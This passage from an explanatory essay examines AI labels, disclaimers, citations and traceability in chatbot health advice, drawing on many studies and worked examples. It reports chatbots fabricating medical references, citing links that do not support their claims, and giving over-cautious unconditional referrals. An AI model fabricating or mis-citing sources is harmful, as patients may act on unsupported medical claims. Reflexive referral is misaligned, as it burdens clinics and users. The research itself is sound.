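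That study offers several explanations that could apply to health. People may accept that a chatbot misleads others but doubt that it misleads them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. They may also need to feel personally at risk before they act on a warning, as with advice about smoking or diet. A general warning about mistakes doesn't make clear to the woman with the tight chest that the answer about her own symptoms could be wrong.

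### When "AI" sounds like an authority

A label saying that advice came from AI can increase trust in that advice among readers who think machines are more objective than people. The clearest warning comes from Lin and Zhang's experiment with Weibo posts, in which the AI label lowered trust in accurate posts and raised it in false ones.

Other studies show smaller signs of the same thing. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' study seem to have made decisions as if the chatbot were a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". One of Todkar's respondents said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. A warning can thus make the AI seem honest, much as a doctor who admits to being unsure about one thing may seem more trustworthy about everything else.

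A label may also make people feel that they understand the system. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* mentions earlier research in which a false sense of understanding made users rely on AI advice more.

Whether an "AI" label raises or lowers trust probably depends on where the reader would otherwise have assumed the advice came from. Suppose a man's sister forwards him a paragraph about his liver, and he assumes she found it on some forum. If the messaging app told him that a well-known chatbot had written it, he might well trust it more. That would be good for him if the paragraph was right, but he couldn't tell from the label whether it was.

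### A reason to check

The strongest argument for labels is that they may change what people do with the advice, even if they do not change how people rate it. A reader who sees "made by AI" might look the advice up or ring the clinic. The label alone cannot show whether the advice is right, but checking it can.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, people would follow 56 right ones and 14 harmful ones. Suppose the label leads one in five of those who would have followed an answer to check it first, and that a check exposes 60% of harmful answers and wrongly discredits 3% of right ones. The label then prevents about 1.7 harmful choices and about 0.3 good ones. It stops nearly as much harm as the plain label did and loses far less good advice. Yet the share of answers that people follow falls only from 70% to 68%, a change that an experiment measuring average trust could easily miss.

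There is weak evidence that AI labels prompt people to check advice. Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether they would need to search for more information. The average response was higher under the AI label than under the doctor label for accurate AI answers (3.75 against 3.30), inaccurate AI answers (3.94 against 3.69) and doctors' answers (3.96 against 3.78), but none of these differences was significant.

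*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that participants distinguished most clearly between styles of advice when they believed AI had written it. When they believed an expert had written it, they responded mainly to how readable it was. An AI label may therefore make people read more critically, though the study compared styles of advice rather than correct and incorrect advice. The study also found that correct labels helped only modestly and that incorrect ones distorted people's judgement, which is a risk wherever a detector might label a doctor's own letter as AI-generated.

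People who already know they are using AI do not check its health advice very often. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, while 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, so these users were more hesitant to act on a chatbot's advice but no more likely to verify it.

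People do not always check a chatbot's claims, even when checking is easy. Liao and Sundar gave participants a website for verifying the claims, and it made people more sceptical. But only about half of the 477 adults used it, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study.

Checking also takes some knowledge. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that many users cannot reliably verify a medical answer, so their real decision is whether to ask a chatbot a particular question at all. A label on the answer comes too late for that decision. But users don't always have to judge the medicine themselves to verify an answer. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group mostly searched the web or went straight to trusted sites, and they named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot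 users did.

Researchers have rarely observed what people do after reading health advice from AI. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice comes largely from what they say they intend to do. An experiment could instead give both correct and incorrect advice to two groups, one that sees an AI label and one that doesn't. It could then record whether people check a second source or contact a clinic, and whether doing so changes their decisions.

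If labels work by prompting people to check the advice, they should help the man with the portal message more than the woman with the chatbot, because without a notice he has no reason to question a message sent under his doctor's name.

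## Disclosures that say more than "made by AI"

A label that prompts people to check advice is not much use if they have nothing to check it against. "Made by AI" gives the man with the portal message a reason to doubt the reassurance about his liver, but no way to find out whether it is sound. A fuller notice could include the source for each claim, whether a clinician read the draft, and whom to call.

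### Five things a reader could trace

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) divide this extra information into five kinds of traceability, the ability to trace a claim to its origin and support. The table applies them to an invented version of the man's message: "A mildly raised ALT is common and usually harmless. Repeat the blood test in three months." ALT is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. In this example, the man also takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can harm the liver.

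| Kind | Question it answers | What the notice could show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what wrote this, and when? | A language model drafted it for the clinic on 3 November |
| Claim | Which source supports which statement? | "Usually harmless" links to a guideline, and "three months" has no source |
| Evidence | How good is the source, and whom does it cover? | The guideline is from 2024 and covers adults who take no drugs that affect the liver |
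| Procedure | What went into the answer? | The model searched guidelines but not his medication list, and no clinician read the draft |
| Correction | Has anyone changed it since? | On 5 November the clinic changed "three months" to "two weeks" because of his methotrexate |

A plain AI label covers only part of the first row. The evidence row contains the warning that matters most to this man, because the guideline may be right about most people but not apply to him.

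Peng and Feng pair the five kinds with four things a reader can do. The man inspects the message by looking for its sources, and notices that "three months" has none. He triangulates by comparing the message with an independent source, such as a national health service's page on methotrexate. A second chatbot would be a poor choice, since it may draw on the same web pages as the first. He calibrates by accepting that a raised ALT is common while doubting that his can wait. He escalates by ringing the clinic or a pharmacist.

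Readers can skip or repeat these steps. The woman with the tight chest should go straight to the last one.

As Peng and Feng state, nobody has tested the framework as a whole. They built it from a selective reading of earlier research and offer its parts as hypotheses. One is that linking individual claims to their sources will help readers judge an answer better than a general list of sources will. The liver example also shows a weakness, since the evidence row helps the man only if he knows that methotrexate affects the liver.

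### Do the links support the answer?

Many chatbots already provide the citations this scheme calls for. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether cited pages contain what an answer claims.

The researchers took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, the doctors' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum AskDocs. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered it and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into individual statements and compared every statement with each page the answer linked to. A statement counted as supported if at least one page backed it. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time.

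| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but nearly a third of statements still lacked support. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found about the same for the newer GPT-4o with web search.

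That third includes both statements with no source and statements whose linked source does not back them. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in just over 20% of its answers, so every statement in those answers counted as unsupported. If those answers were of typical length, about 87% of the statements in the remaining answers had support. Readers can see when an answer has no links. A link that does not back the statement is more deceptive, but it was less common than the one-third figure suggests.

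GPT-4 with web search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, compared with around 30% of its answers to the questions from Reddit. Patients' own questions are probably more like the ones from Reddit.

An unsupported statement can still be true. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had three models assess 97 clinical trials for bias. The models' judgements were broadly right 90% to 98% of the time, yet the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of their claims. GPT-5's claims were supported only slightly more often than those of the much older GPT-3.5. The checking program compared each claim with only five passages, so it may have missed support elsewhere in a report. Even so, a reader who rejected every unsupported claim would probably reject many correct ones.

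### References in newer chatbots

Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18% to 50% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which leaves readers fewer references to check but also fewer that could mislead them.

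*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49% of the model's citations on orthopaedic topics were correct in every detail. The paper calls this an upper bound on reliability, because nobody checked whether the cited studies supported the claims. But it also counted citations with small typing errors as failures, even though a reader could often still find the right study.

Patients who don't ask for references may get none. In February 2026, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues put 20 questions about varicose veins to five public chatbots under default settings (*Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions*, 2026). Two clinicians gave the answers a typical score of 4 out of 5 for overall quality, but the chatbots averaged between 0 and 0.25 on a four-point scale of visible sourcing designed for health websites.

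Doctors do not necessarily cite more than chatbots do, and their involvement can even make the references worse. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* found that assessors rated physicians' replies on Reddit below chatbots' answers on everything except referencing, where the two were similar. In *Evolving Consultation*, 44% of the references in answers that ophthalmologists wrote with ChatGPT-4o's help were fabricated, compared with 5% in the model's own answers, though the researchers did not test that difference statistically.

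### How a list of links can stop people checking

Peng and Feng distinguish between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. A list of links at the bottom of an answer helps with the first question at most. They argue that when checking takes a lot of work, the list can become a "stopping cue", where readers see the links, feel that the answer has been researched, and move on.

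This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier experiment in which a supporting citation made physicians much less likely to resist a model's wrong answers. It could also cancel out the benefit of the links. In the earlier example of 100 answers, checking by one reader in five prevented about 1.7 harmful choices. If links made checking perfectly accurate but halved the number of readers who checked, checking would prevent only 1.4.

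Peng and Feng suggest attaching links to individual claims, with each link opening at the relevant passage, and flagging claims that have no support. Readers of the liver message might be more likely to phone if they saw that "three months" had no source than if they saw a tidy list of three guidelines.

### The disappearing disclaimer

Reading a warning inside the answer takes less effort than following a link. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

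Disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, where an error could quickly do harm. Across all years, they appeared in 2.5% of those answers, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment.

The decline is less certain than the percentages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. For medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but this does not match its results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%.

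Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued. Model answers had apparently stopped including a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, but they still advised people to see one.

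Later counts show no simple trend. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every answer to 25 written questions about low back pain but in none of their answers to five questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of the older GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. The wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer may matter as much as the model's age. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to what patients see now.

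A warning that appeared mostly under bad answers could help readers tell good answers from bad, but bringing back a fixed disclaimer would not. Suppose the warning appeared under 12 of the 20 harmful answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, and cut the share of people following those answers from 70% to 30%. It would prevent 4.8 harmful choices and 3.2 good ones, whereas the plain label in the earlier example prevented 2 harmful choices and 8 good ones.

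There is little sign that models add disclaimers more often where their answers are more often harmful. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no linear relationship between disclaimers and harm, so readers could not have relied on the disclaimers to identify dangerous answers.

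### Stated uncertainty and a route to a human

A model could also indicate its confidence in its advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Some answers were tentative and others confident, and about half had a disclaimer. Participants generally found the chatbot confident, even when its answers were tentative. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

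The accuracy of the advice affected trust much more. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, a far clearer difference than in the earlier experiment with GPT-3's answers. Still, 36% of participants agreed that an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate.

This is weak evidence about wording. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently or randomise the order of the exchanges, and no clinician reviewed their decisions about which answers were inaccurate. Participants also reported only what they would do, so the study did not measure their actual behaviour.

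Research is divided on whether disclaimers lead people to consult a professional. Reis and colleagues cite work by Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) suggesting that disclaimers alone may hardly affect users. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary on conversational assistants, in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

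Advice to see a doctor has the same problem as a fixed disclaimer if it appears in every answer. In the 2026 study by Reis and colleagues, 85% of answers included unconditional advice to see a professional, although a third of the queries were mild enough for online advice to suffice at first. Over-cautious referrals can fill clinics with people who did not need to come.

*Urgent* referrals were more selective, with only 15 of 213 going to people with low-urgency problems. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries lacked a clear instruction to see a professional. GPT-4o rated the answers, and for some models its ratings agreed only moderately well with doctors' ratings, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, users could evidently learn more about their situation from an urgent referral than from general advice to see a doctor.

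A phone number, which California's AB 3030 effectively requires on unreviewed messages, makes that advice easier to follow.

### The burden of checking

Checking even one answer can be slow. In the SourceCheckup study, an average answer from GPT-4 with web search had about six statements and just under two working sources, so a reader who compared every statement with every source would make about ten comparisons. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, even researchers took between 10 and 60 minutes per evidence review to assess and fact-check the models' answers.

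Many patients would struggle to read the chatbots' answers. Health writers often aim for the American sixth grade, the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old, and all five chatbots that Zhong and colleagues tested wrote above it. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four newer chatbots on a wrist injury. By one common formula, ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity wrote at about an eighth- or ninth-grade level, and Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash at an eleventh-grade level. Of the 44 answers, eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and all eight came from Copilot and Gemini, so in this small test the answers that most needed checking were also the hardest to read. None of the eight was potentially harmful.

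Language and location also make the sources harder to check. In the SourceCheckup study, at least 85% of each model's links led to American sites, whose information may not match the drugs or guidelines a patient in Lyon would encounter. Paywalls were a smaller obstacle, affecting 3% to 7% of working links.

Peng and Feng distinguish technically available evidence from evidence that the intended reader can find and understand with reasonable effort. A detailed notice could improve decisions on average but mainly help people who have time, education and a doctor they can call. Xie and colleagues describe a related risk, an "attention gradient", in which patients who bring detailed AI summaries to an appointment get more of the clinician's attention than those who cannot afford the tools. Both concerns are plausible, but neither team measured the effect.

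### Who should do the checking

These burdens are a strong argument for having developers and health institutions do most of the checking. A developer can build a check once and run it for every user. SourceCheckup matched doctors' verdicts about as well as the doctors matched each other, so a chatbot could run a similar check before showing an answer and remove or flag unsupported claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* takes this approach, verifying, tracing and correcting each claim separately.

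Peng and Feng add that even skilled users cannot inspect evidence that the interface hides. They argue that developers should not present a source feature as a safety guarantee unless the system tests whether sources match claims. They want public health agencies to publish dated, multilingual guidance that chatbots can retrieve, with a record of changes. Xie and colleagues would likewise require vendors and institutions to verify AI advice in proportion to its risk.

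Automated checks have limits. GPT-4 disagreed with the doctors' majority on 12% of the pairs, and finding a supporting page does not show that the page is right or that it fits the patient. Records of which sources people open could expose private health worries. Peng and Feng also warn that small organisations may be unable to afford the technical systems, which would favour large institutions over community sources.

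The main objection to fuller notices is that people will not read them. Only about half the people in Liao and Sundar's experiment used the verification website. Even people who intend to check may not judge better. Peng and Feng cite an experiment on misleading images in which training made people more willing to run a reverse image search but no better at recognising misinformation.

Peng and Feng propose a layered notice, with one short line on top and details below for anyone who wants them. The choice of that line matters most. For the man, "Drafted by AI without checking your medicines; call the clinic before relying on it" would be more useful than the model's name or a list of guidelines. But a clinic that knows enough to write that line could have someone check the draft against his medicines before sending it, which would protect him even if he never read the notice.
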